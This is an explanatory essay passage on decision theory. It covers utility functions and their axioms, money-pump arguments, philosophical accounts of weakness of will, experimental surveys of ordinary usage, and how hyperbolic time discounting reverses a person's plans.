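# Weakness of will, time discounting and the utility-maximising agent

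## What does it mean for behaviour to follow a utility function?

In decision theory, philosophers and economists study the reasoning behind an agent's choices and how those choices ought to fit with the agent's beliefs and desires. The standard model is an agent who maximises utility. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers or, where chance plays a part, options with higher expected numbers. Much of economics rests on this model, including consumer theory and game theory.

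People often seem not to follow a utility function. They do things they think are worse than the alternatives, abandon plans as temptation gets closer, want different things when angry than when calm, and sometimes cannot tell which of two things they want. Whether any of this is inconsistent with having a utility function depends on what having one involves, which is less than the phrase suggests.

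### From preferences to numbers

When choices involve no risk, and a person can compare any two of a finite set of options without her rankings forming a loop, one can list the options from worst to best and number them in order. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 serves as well as 1, 2, 900. Order alone is not enough for choices that involve chance, as a calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. An even chance of an option numbered 2 or an option numbered 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

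Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way round this by using preferences over gambles. Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is ¾, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. If we gave Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but Bangkok's utility is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

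This procedure takes for granted that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preference:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered an apple or an orange, she ranks one higher or ranks them equal, and never finds that she cannot compare them.
- Transitivity: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, then she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
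- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Someone who crosses a road to pick up a $10 note accepts a minute chance of death for a modest gain, so even death has a place on her scale.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides, with the same probability, leaves a ranking as it was. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

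They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery by Σ p × u, the sum of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

We cannot infer from this how she makes up her mind. She may go by habit, or by whatever her sister did last year. The theorem shows only that if the resulting preferences meet its conditions, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. It gives no reason to think she has a utility function in her head. In this construction, Cardiff has the higher number because she prefers it, whatever her reasons.

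Independence is the condition that people most famously break. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents using a hundred numbered tickets, one of them drawn at random. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. The only change was to tickets that paid the same under both options. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Many people who see this still find nothing foolish in the pattern, so breaking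 the conditions does not by itself show that someone has made a mistake.

### Draining money from a cycle

The best-known argument against breaking the axioms concerns transitivity. Circular preferences arise easily. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a man called Jay can choose a very stimulating job that pays badly, a fairly stimulating one that pays decently, or a dull one that pays very well. He prefers the very stimulating job to the fairly stimulating one, and the fairly stimulating one to the dull one, because each time the extra pay seems too small to make up for the less interesting work. But he prefers the dull job to the very stimulating one, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

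Alex, an example in the same entry, has such cyclic preferences among computers. He prefers type A to type B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar each time to swap for the type he prefers. He starts with a type C computer and $100. A trader offers him a B for his C and a dollar, and he accepts. He then trades the B and a dollar for an A, and the A and a dollar for a C. He now has the type of computer he started with but only $97, and the trader can repeat the cycle. This is the "money pump", which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed in 1955 from an idea in Ramsey.

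The argument is weak as it stands, because Alex doesn't know in advance which trades he will be offered. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives this objection and a repair. If Alex knew all three offers in advance, he would reason backwards. He would see that once he held A he would pay to return to C, so accepting the second trade would leave him with C and $97. He prefers B with $99, so he would make the first trade, which he is happy with, and refuse the second.

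The repaired version puts the payment first. Suppose Alex owns a type A computer, and the trader asks for a dollar to go away. If Alex refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, the trader offers to swap A for C. Alex can foresee that he would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The opening offer is therefore in effect a choice between A less a dollar and B, and he prefers A less a dollar. He knowingly pays to keep a computer that he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

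The conclusion still depends on several assumptions, which *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Another is that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get the preferred thing. The agent is also assumed to consider only the options still open to him at each point, and to trust himself to choose rationally later. The last assumption is that if a set of preferences would force an irrational choice in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational even for someone who never meets the trader, so the argument is not a practical warning about traders.

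Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, questions the standard by which Alex has lost. Judged by his preferences over whole outcomes, every trade he made was an improvement. She argues that the sense of loss comes from a more basic desire, such as the desire for money, and that the argument against circular preferences fails without one. But if basic desires are the standard, Alex can avoid the loss without giving up his circular preferences. He could refuse a trade at the crucial moment even though he prefers its result, or let his preferences shift for a while. On her view, only an agent who also wants his dispositions to choose to be stable, over time and across situations, has to give up circular preferences. This seriously limits the argument, though perhaps less in practice than in theory, since most people who make plans want some of that stability.

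### Three things called utility

So far "utility" has meant a number that represents preferences. The word has other uses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One use of a utility function is to summarise a person's choices. Economists use it this way when they work with revealed preference, the ranking inferred from what a person actually chooses. Completeness then holds automatically, because a person facing two options always ends up doing something.

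Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more choiceworthy than another. This judgement is separate from the choice and helps to explain it. On this view, utility measures the agent's own evaluations. A person may have no judgement about some pairs of options, and her choices may not match the judgements she does have.

Utility can also mean well-being, or how good things are for a person. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome thinks this use has done so much damage that philosophers should drop it. Someone who gives up a holiday to nurse a neighbour may prefer to do so and be worse off for it. Even if she always preferred what was better for her, the numbers for her utility and her well-being could differ. Suppose, in Broome's example, that the goodness of a day depends on the hours she spends thinking about philosophy. One hour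 for certain may well be better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. If utility were well-being, the two options would have to be equally good, since they have the same expectation. The theorem does not require this, because it allows utility to rise more and more slowly as well-being rises, in which case risk to her well-being is bad for her.

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951 that one could square von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of utility. Their scale is convenient for stating laws of behaviour but has no special ethical standing. John Harsanyi disagreed and held that the numbers measure how much a person's goals matter to her. Broome replies that Harsanyi inferred this from the word "utility", though he grants that Harsanyi's work contained a better argument. So a person could meet all four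 conditions while making herself steadily more miserable, and breaking one of them need not harm her.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. If we assign 1 to whatever a person did on each occasion last year and 0 to everything else she could have done, then she maximised that function all year. We can construct a function in the same way for her brother, who gave up smoking in March and started again in April.

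The triviality problem is most serious where utility is only a summary of choices. In *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, Ostapiuk (2022) argues that traditional revealed preference theory cannot accommodate people who fail to do what they think best. If whatever a person picks is by definition what she most prefers, she cannot choose against her preferences, and the statement that she maximises utility is a tautology.

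The four conditions rule out a circle of preferences, which breaks transitivity, but only under a given description of the options. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but chooses mountaineering over staying at home. Her preferences seem to form a circle. She may explain that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, while staying at home after turning down Rome is not. Staying at home then counts as two different options, and her preferences no longer form a circle. Redescribing the outcomes also makes the choices of Allais's subjects consistent with the conditions. Getting nothing when one could have had $2,400 for certain brings a regret that getting nothing in the other lottery does not, so the two outcomes differ.

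Some of these redescriptions are plainly right, because a person may sensibly care about cowardice and regret. But one can always find another redescription. Alex could say that a type A computer offered on a Tuesday is different from the same computer offered on a Wednesday, and then no sequence of trades would ever show his preferences to be inconsistent. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is to stop treating expected utility as a test that people can fail and use it to organise what is known about their beliefs and desires. The other is to restrict the descriptions. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a strict rule of this kind, under which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This works, but it requires a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which the four conditions do not contain.

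### Two standards and one evening

To say that behaviour departs from a utility function, one must therefore specify what the behaviour is supposed to match. The claim can mean either that a person's choices are inconsistent with one another, as Alex's are if the descriptions of the options are held fixed, or that a choice conflicts with the person's considered preference. Her considered preference is what she ranks higher when calm, informed and reflecting.

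Incoherent choices and choices that conflict with considered preferences are different problems, and either can occur without the other. A man who thinks every night that he should stop after two drinks, and every night has five, is consistent in what he does. Jay might reflect for a week, calm and well informed, and still have circular preferences. An observer can often detect incoherence from choices alone, but detecting a gap between choice and considered preference takes other evidence, such as what people say or the plans they make. Once such gaps are possible, it is much harder to recover someone's utility from her behaviour.

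The authority of the calm ranking is also open to doubt. Ostapiuk recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which Captain Ahab begs his crew not to cauterise the stump of his leg. They do it anyway, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling pointed out that the gratitude comes from a man who is no longer in pain, and concluded that he did not know which Ahab to believe. Ostapiuk sides with intentions formed by reason. That seems right for most ordinary temptations, but less obviously right for Ahab.

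At nine o'clock on the evening before an exam, a student judges that another hour of revision would be best, all things considered. Nothing prevents her from revising, but she knowingly watches a series instead. Philosophers call this akrasia, which is free, intentional action against one's own present judgement of what is best overall. Her choices may be as regular as the drinker's, even though they go against her considered preference.

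Suppose instead that last week she ranked a good mark above an evening off, but tonight, with the evening off now available, she ranks them the other way round. Time discounting, which gives less weight to later goods, can produce this reversal when the discount is steepest over short delays. She may still act as she now judges best, so she need not be akratic. Her fault is that she has ranked the same two dated outcomes inconsistently. If last week's ranking was the considered one, there is also a gap between her considered ranking and what she does tonight.

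Suppose instead she quarrels with her flatmate at eight and spends the next three hours writing furious messages. Anger is a visceral state, a condition like hunger or pain that changes what a person wants while it lasts. Her choice conflicts with what she prefers when calm. It is also incoherent if she would rank the same ways of spending the evening differently when angry and when calm, unless revising while furious is a different option from revising in peace, which it may well be.

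Finally, she may be unable to revise because she does not know whether she wants the degree at all or would rather take the apprenticeship her uncle has offered. She prefers neither, but she is not indifferent between them, since a slightly higher wage in the apprenticeship would not settle the matter. Her preferences, understood as judgements, are incomplete. They therefore fail the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and no single utility function represents them. Whatever she does tonight will look like a choice, but since she has no considered preference between the degree and the apprenticeship, she cannot be acting against one.

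## Can a person freely act against their own judgement of what is best?

In Plato's *Protagoras* (358b–c), Socrates claims that nobody who knows, or even believes, that a better course of action is open to them continues with their present one. On this view, a student who says that she ought to be revising while she watches her series does not believe, at that moment, that revising would be better.

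His claim concerns overall judgements. People often choose things they think are worse in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) begins with Julie, who picks the more expensive of two holidays. Her choice isn't odd, because she presumably thinks a week in Paris rather than Peoria is worth the extra money. It would be odd if she weighed the money and everything else, concluded that Peoria was better, and still chose Paris. Philosophers call that conclusion the agent's "better judgement". The phrase means only a judgement about which option is better, and that judgement may be poor.

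Aristotle objected that Socrates was contradicting what we plainly see. But his own account comes close to the view he criticised, as Tappolet's *Self-control and Akrasia* explains. Aristotle thought that the akratic person knows what is right but is not using the knowledge, like someone who is asleep, mad or drunk. A drunk man may know his address in this sense but be unable to give it to a taxi driver. This account hardly allows for a person who does the wrong thing while fully aware that it is wrong, as the student seems to.

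### Hare's argument that it cannot happen

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a version of Socrates's view in 1952. He began from the thought that judgements about what one ought to do guide conduct, which a judgement that one stone is rounder than another does not. The rest of his argument takes four steps:

- A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
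- No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, of the form "Let me do this."
- So "I ought to do this" entails "Let me do this", and anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement also accepts the command.
- To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, provided that the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able.

Hare held that, whenever they can, people do what they think they ought to do, and that this is true by the meaning of the words. It follows that if someone could have revised and did not, she never fully judged that she ought to. This is a stronger claim than that behaviour is good evidence of what people think.

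Hare explained apparent cases of akrasia in two ways. Some people cannot do what they think they ought to do, like Medea, whom Hare took to be helpless against her passions. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say they ought to do it. Both things surely happen, but J. L. Austin described a case that seems to be neither. An ice-cream bombe at a college dinner has one segment for each person at the table. Austin is tempted to take two, and does. He doesn't lose control of himself, or snatch the ice cream and wolf it down. People often give in to temptation, he remarked, "with calm and even with finesse". Nothing in the story suggests that he only pretends to accept the rule of one segment each.

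The last step of Hare's argument is probably its weakest. He called it a tautology, but people seem to tell themselves sincerely to get out of bed and then stay there. If sincere acceptance required only some inclination to obey, his argument would leave akrasia possible.

Rejecting the link between judgement and action altogether would be worse, as Hare saw, because doing what one thinks worst would then be no stranger than picking up a stone that is not the roundest nearby. Michael Bratman later added that working out what is best would have no closer connection to action than working out what would be chic, which matters only to people who care about being chic. Yet people ordinarily decide what to do by asking what would be best. A good account of akrasia therefore has to link judgement to action closely enough to make akrasia puzzling, but not so closely that it becomes impossible.

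### Davidson's two judgements

Donald Davidson tried to supply such a link in 1970, in a paper called "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" By his definition, a person who does *b* acts incontinently, an older word for akratically, if and only if she does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a* than *b*. He thought that nobody could prove that such actions exist, and he was certain that they do. He traced the impression that they are impossible to two attractive principles:

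- P1: if a person wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
- P2: if a person judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*.

If the student judges that revising would be better than watching a series, P2 implies that she wants to revise more, and P1 then implies that she will revise if she intentionally does either. But she is intentionally watching the series. So it seems that either one of the principles is false or she never made the judgement.

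Davidson kept both principles and distinguished between two kinds of judgement. His definition contains the words "all things considered", and P2 does not. He suggested that practical reasoning starts with judgements that are relative to some consideration. The student can judge that revising is better in light of the exam and that watching is better in light of how tired she is, without contradiction, because neither judgement commits her to an overall conclusion. She can then take everything she thinks relevant together and judge that, in light of all of it, revising is better. This all-things-considered judgement is still a claim about what a set of reasons favours, whereas the unconditional judgement is simply that revising is better.

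The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her with Hercule Poirot, who may find that the evidence he has seen points on balance to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty, since he might want more evidence first. On Davidson's account, the akratic person similarly judges that her reasons, taken together, favour revising, but does not go on to judge unconditionally that revising is better. On Tenenbaum's reading of Davidson in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, she judges unconditionally that watching is better, so P1 and P2 are true of her after all.

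She has not contradicted herself, because what her reasons favour is logically separate from what is better. But Davidson still thought her irrational, because she violates what he called the principle of continence, which requires a person to perform the action she judges best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. She has a reason to watch the series, since it is fun, but given what she thinks about the balance of reasons, she has no reason to watch it *rather than* revise. Davidson concluded that she cannot make full sense of what she is doing.

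Bratman's 1979 example of Sam is a problem for this solution. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine late at night, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend tells him that his reasons for abstaining seem clearly stronger than his reasons for drinking, and asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

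Sam seems to have concluded unconditionally that abstaining is better. Unlike Poirot, he is not waiting for more evidence. Davidson has to deny that Sam has reached this conclusion, because P1 and P2 together rule out acting against an unconditional judgement. His account allows akrasia only against conditional judgements, so Hare's conclusion still holds for unconditional ones. Most philosophers who have since written on the subject think this is not enough, and Sam's case supports them.

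### Has the akratic person changed her mind?

A follower of Socrates could refuse to take such people at their word. Tenenbaum asks why what someone says should be better evidence of her judgement than what she does. Perhaps she changes her mind when the moment comes, acts on her new judgement, then changes back and regrets what she did. This is easy to imagine given the psychologist George Ainslie's finding, in his work on discounting, that a reward's attraction can rise sharply as it gets near. The reply fits Sam's case poorly, because he declares his judgement with the glass in his hand, but most people who give in to temptation don't say what they judge best as they do it.

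Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told him risqué stories about her marriage. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to her and could end his career, and he has resisted the temptation many times. At a party where everyone is gossiping, he finally tells one and immediately thinks he has done something tremendously stupid. If he changed his mind, he dropped a stable, well-grounded judgement for reasons he could see were bad, then returned to it a moment later, without learning anything new either time. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, so saying that he changed his mind loses its apparent advantage of sparing him a charge of irrationality.

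The argument is convincing for judgements as settled as the lawyer's. It is weaker for a judgement formed an hour ago or only half believed, as the student's thought about another hour of revision might be. Tenenbaum similarly concludes that we can more easily attribute akrasia to people who act against what they know to be good than to people who act against what they merely believe to be good.

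### How strong desires differ from irresistible ones

Alfred Mele explains akrasia by arguing that the strength of a desire does not always match the value a person places on its object. One cause is closeness, since a reward within reach can influence us out of proportion to what we think it is worth on reflection. Sam may place very little value on another glass of wine and still want it more than he wants a clear head. Mele thus gives up P2. On his view, judging something better usually affects how much a person wants it but does not determine it.

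This makes akrasia easy to understand, but akrasia then starts to look like compulsion. If a desire that Sam thinks worthless moves him to drink, it may seem to control him from outside, and it is then unclear why we should call his drinking free.

Gary Watson argued in 1977 that the akratic person is no freer than the compulsive one. Tappolet's encyclopedia entry, *Weakness of Will*, sets out his reasoning, which begins by asking why someone like Sam does not resist. If Sam chose not to, Watson thought, he has changed his judgement about what to do. If he made too little effort because he thought the effort was not worth making, he has again changed his judgement. If he misjudged how much effort he needed, he made a mistake, which is a different fault from akrasia. Watson concluded that such a person is unable to resist. He still distinguished weakness from compulsion, because normal powers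 of self-control would have been enough to defeat the weak person's desire but not a compulsive one. We can blame the weak person for never having developed those powers.

Watson assumes part of what he sets out to prove. He treats choosing not to resist as a sign that one no longer judges resistance best, which anyone who thinks akrasia possible will deny. If Sam can choose to drink while judging it best to abstain, he can also choose not to make an effort that he judges he should make. Another objection is that, as Tappolet points out, we hold people responsible for their akratic actions, and neglecting to build up one's self-control is a distinct failure. When the lawyer's client finds out what he did, she will be angry with him for telling the story, whatever he did or failed to do about his character over the previous ten years. Still, Watson's description may well be right about people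 who watch themselves with horror as they do what they hate. Mele's account covers both these people and Austin at his dinner, and we cannot tell where freedom ends from the difference in the force of their desires alone.

### Holton on broken resolutions

In 1999 Richard Holton argued that philosophers had been wrong to use the phrase "weakness of will" for action against one's better judgement, which he called akrasia. He used "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too readily, where a resolution is an intention formed to withstand a contrary desire one expects to feel later.

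Suppose a woman resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because she expects to feel lazy on Tuesday. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she broke her leg that morning, since it was then reasonable to give up the plan. Holton thought no purely descriptive test could replace this judgement about what was reasonable.

Akrasia and breaking a resolution can each occur without the other. A smoker who thinks it would be best to stop, but has never resolved to, is akratic with every cigarette yet breaks no resolution. The runner may decide on Tuesday evening that running is bad for her knees after all. She is not akratic if she then does what she now thinks best, but she has still abandoned her resolution at the first sign of the laziness it was meant to defeat. Holton remarked in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that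 it is all too easy to see how a later desire could overcome an earlier resolution, which is why he asks about strength.

Tenenbaum doubts that revising a resolution is ever a fault in itself. He imagines a man with anorexic tendencies who has resolved never to eat dessert. When someone serves him one, he reconsiders, decides that he should enjoy himself more and stop being a slave to the scale, and eats it. This isn't weakness of will, and Holton can agree, since his account covers only unreasonable revisions. Tenenbaum's other example is harder for Holton's account. A man notices that social drinking always leads him back to his old habits, and judges that he should never drink. He makes no resolution (an intention designed to combat temptation), and then has a beer at a party. His failing seems exactly the same as if he had made one, and in both cases he acts against his judgement.

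### What ordinary speakers call weakness of will

Holton also claimed that his account matched ordinary usage, and Mele tested this on university students. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) reports Mele's results. When he asked students to define "weakness of will", eleven (about 15%) mentioned doing something one knew or believed one should not do, and only one mentioned doing something one had decided or resolved not to do. When he offered two descriptions, 49% chose acting against what one believed or knew, 33% chose acting against a decision or intention, and 18% thought neither was more accurate.

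Mele then described Joe, a smoker of forty years, who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to smoke his last cigarette that night. Joe tells his wife that he has not decided to quit and will have to psych himself up to do it. He never makes the decision, and he lights a cigarette minutes after waking. Joe therefore acts against his judgement without breaking a resolution. Of the students surveyed, 80% agreed that he "displays some weakness of will" and 16% disagreed. When Mele asked instead whether Joe "does not display any weakness of will", the answers should have mirrored the first set, but only 58% disagreed and 38% agreed. In a further version with a yes-or-no question, 73% said that Joe displayed some weakness of will.

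May and Holton thought that the story and the question were both flawed. In the story, Joe could seem to have resolved to make a decision, and so to have broken a resolution of a kind. The question asked about "some weakness of will", which is a very weak claim to agree to. They also gave little weight to the definitions, because people are better at recognising cases of a concept than at stating the principle behind it.

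In their own experiments each participant read one story and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether the character displayed weakness of will in a particular action. The first experiment had 97 participants and four characters:

- Newman thinks it best to diet and plans to, but after two weeks he eats a colleague's donuts.
- Christabel, a married Victorian lady, thinks it would be wrong and disastrous to have an affair, but plans to have one and goes ahead.
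- Rocky has promised his mother not to play tackle football and thinks it best not to, but decides to play. He then stays away because he is afraid.
- Kima thinks it best to seduce a colleague, and does.

The stories differ in more than judgement and resolution, so May and Holton ran a second experiment with 274 students and a single character. Carl has always wanted to go skydiving but thinks, on his doctor's advice, that it is best not to. The versions differ in what he resolves to do and whether he jumps. The average ratings were as follows.

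| What the character acts against | Four characters (97 people) | Carl the skydiver (274 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

In both experiments, acting against a judgement and breaking a resolution each raised the ratings significantly. This counts against Holton's original claim that only resolutions matter. The results also count against Mele's view, which May and Holton took to be that either failing is enough. Only half of the participants agreed that Christabel was weak-willed, and only half agreed about Rocky, compared with 74% for Newman. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary notion is a cluster, in which several features count towards calling someone weak-willed and no short definition covers all the cases.

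Carl's low scores need explaining, since the average was only at the midpoint even when he went against both his judgement and his resolution. May and Holton suspected that people are slower to see weakness in an action that isn't morally bad. In a third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who has resolved to stay in and read but gives in and goes out with friends. When he had planned to read French classics, his weakness was rated 5.73 if the friends meant to drink and pick fights with local immigrant children, and 5.23 if they meant to have pizza and watch a film. When he had planned to read Nazi literature, the ratings were 5.52 and 4.89. The effect of the bad action was barely significant (p = .045) and, at about half a point, only around half the typical drop between the first two experiments. Jumping out of a plane also takes courage, which may have made some people reluctant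 to call it weak.

### Is akrasia always irrational?

Davidson thought that every akratic action is irrational. Robert Audi and Alison McIntyre, both writing in 1990, and Nomy Arpaly in 2000 disagreed, arguing that a better judgement can be mistaken or unjustified like any other. Audi granted that acting against it always counts to some degree against an action's rationality, but he thought the action could still be rational on balance if it fitted the person's own beliefs and wants and the judgement did not. McIntyre added that people can be more sensitive to their reasons than they can recognise. Her example was Huckleberry Finn, who fails to hand over a runaway slave although he thinks he should.

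Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to take a PhD in chemistry. During the programme she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. She reconsiders from time to time, but each time she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should persevere. She has very good reasons to leave, since her talents do not suit a career in chemistry and the students who are thriving are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse, purely because of her feelings and against her judgement. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally, even if she cannot make sense of what she has done. Her judgement that she should stay is only one of her beliefs, and leaving fits far more of her beliefs and desires than staying does.

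Defenders of the traditional view can accept all of this and still find a fault in Emily, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a procedural defect. She disregarded her own conclusion about the balance of her reasons, and that is a flaw in her practical thinking however good her reasons for leaving were. This objection has some force, because a student with a gift for chemistry might quit in the same way during a miserable month, and neither she nor Emily could tell at the time whether leaving was a mistake.

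The dispute is partly about what "irrational" should refer to. Arpaly applies the word to how well an action fits the person's reasons, while her opponents apply it to how the person reasons. McIntyre came to give both some weight. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, observe that her 2006 paper implicitly criticised her own earlier neglect of the procedural side, meaning how the person reasons. She argued there that weakness of will in Holton's sense always involves a failed attempt to manage oneself, but that this failure alone does not justify a charge as severe as irrationality. Holton gives the example of a person who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gives in and drinks, his attempt at self-management has failed, but holding out whatever the consequences would be much less rational.

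McIntyre also noticed a perverse consequence of the traditional view. If acting against one's judgement is always the graver fault, a person who is about to give in does better to change her judgement first. Sam could avoid the graver fault by persuading himself that another glass would help him sleep. McIntyre thinks this would usually make him less rational, and that staying clear-headed about one's reasons while failing to act on them can be "a modest accomplishment". She seems right about Sam. If so, we cannot measure a person's rationality just by how well her actions match her judgements, because she can improve the match by deceiving herself.

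Tamar Schapiro, in work from 2021 and 2022, thinks that treating weakness as a mistake in deliberation understates what goes wrong. On her account, which draws on Kant, an inclination works on a person's "inner animal", an instinctive part of her that perceives the world as full of things to pursue or avoid, and puts pressure on her before she has decided anything. Her task, as someone with a free will, is to treat the inclination as raw material and decide whether to turn it into an aim she can take responsibility for. The weak-willed person abandons this task rather than doing it badly, and lets herself behave as if she were only the animal. Schapiro calls this bad faith, since nobody can really give up the burden of deciding. Her account fits someone who drifts from one episode to the next until two in the morning, but it is less convincing for Austin, who seems to have decided to take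 his second helping of ice cream. It also suggests that weak-willed people arguably do not act at all when they give way, which makes it hard to see how they act intentionally, as Davidson's definition requires.

### What akrasia requires of a preference

Sarah Buss gave another argument against akrasia in 1997. She argued that nobody can make a person intend to do one thing while that person prefers to do another. A robber with a gun gets his victim to hand over her purse intentionally only by making her prefer to hand it over. If preferring an option is the same as judging it better, all things considered, then nobody intentionally acts against her better judgement either. Tappolet replies that preferring an option and judging it better need not be the same. Judging that abstaining is better might mean judging that it would be *appropriate* to prefer abstaining, and Sam could judge that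 without having the preference.

Whether akrasia can conflict with a utility function also depends on what counts as a preference. Under revealed preference theory, as Ostapiuk objected, we cannot even say that Sam is akratic, because the theory counts his drinking as his preference. Hare's argument has much the same effect, because it rules out a sincere judgement that differs from what a person freely does. Defining preference as whatever a person wants most does not help, because by P1 Sam does what he wants most, so he still prefers to drink.

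Sam says he thinks abstaining is better even while he pours the next glass. To describe him this way, we need to distinguish his evaluation, which ranks abstaining above drinking, from his motivation, which ranks drinking higher. Both rankings might satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If so, one utility function would represent what moves him and another would represent what he thinks best.

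## How does discounting the future turn people against their own plans?

Sam's two rankings conflict at a single moment, as he pours the wine. People's rankings can also conflict from one date to another. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin gave the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They thought virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on 1 February. When 1 April arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off, even though this adds an hour. They have learned nothing new about the work since February, but it is now closer.

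Economists explain why people turn against their own plans by time discounting, which means giving less weight to later goods and costs. Whether discounting has this effect depends on how the weight falls as the delay grows.

### Three formulas

In 1937 Paul Samuelson set out the discounted-utility model, which became the standard account of choice over time in economics. A person assigns a utility u to each period, multiplies it by a discount factor δ once for every period of delay, and adds up the results:

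total = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

If the discount factor δ is 0.9 per day, a pleasure worth 100 today counts for 90 if it comes tomorrow and 81 if it comes the day after. Each extra day of delay removes a tenth of the remaining value. Economists call this exponential discounting.

Psychologists working with animals arrived at a different curve. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, traces it to Richard Herrnstein's finding that subjects divide their responses between two streams of reward in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards are. When applied to single rewards, this finding suggests that value falls in inverse proportion to delay, steeply at first and then more gently. Most economists use a simpler substitute, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised in 1968 for transfers between generations and David Laibson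 applied to individuals in the 1990s. It keeps exponential discounting but multiplies the value of all delayed rewards by a further factor, β.

For a single reward, the three formulas are:

- Exponential: value = amount × δ^delay.
- Hyperbolic: value = amount / (1 + k × delay), where k is larger for less patient people.
- β–δ, or quasi-hyperbolic: value = amount if the reward is immediate, and amount × β × δ^delay if it is not. A β below 1 is present bias.

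The "amount" is utility. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out in *Present Bias* that newcomers often forget this and apply the formulas to money. Someone who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market rate of interest, however impatient she is, because she can spend the money whenever she likes.

### How the ranking flips

Suppose a woman can have a treat worth 50 to her at noon on Saturday, or one worth 80 at noon on Sunday. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so value = amount / (1 + delay in days). At noon on Monday, Saturday's treat is worth 50/6 = 8.3 and Sunday's is worth 80/7 = 11.4, so she plans to wait. At noon on Saturday, Saturday's treat is worth 50 and Sunday's is worth 80/2 = 40, so she takes the 50. The two values are equal when Saturday's treat is two thirds of a day away, so she changes her mind at about eight o'clock on Friday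 evening.

On Monday, waiting an extra day for a reward five days away reduces its value by only a seventh. On Saturday, the same wait halves it. Sunday's treat is 60% bigger, which makes up for losing a seventh of the value but not for losing half.

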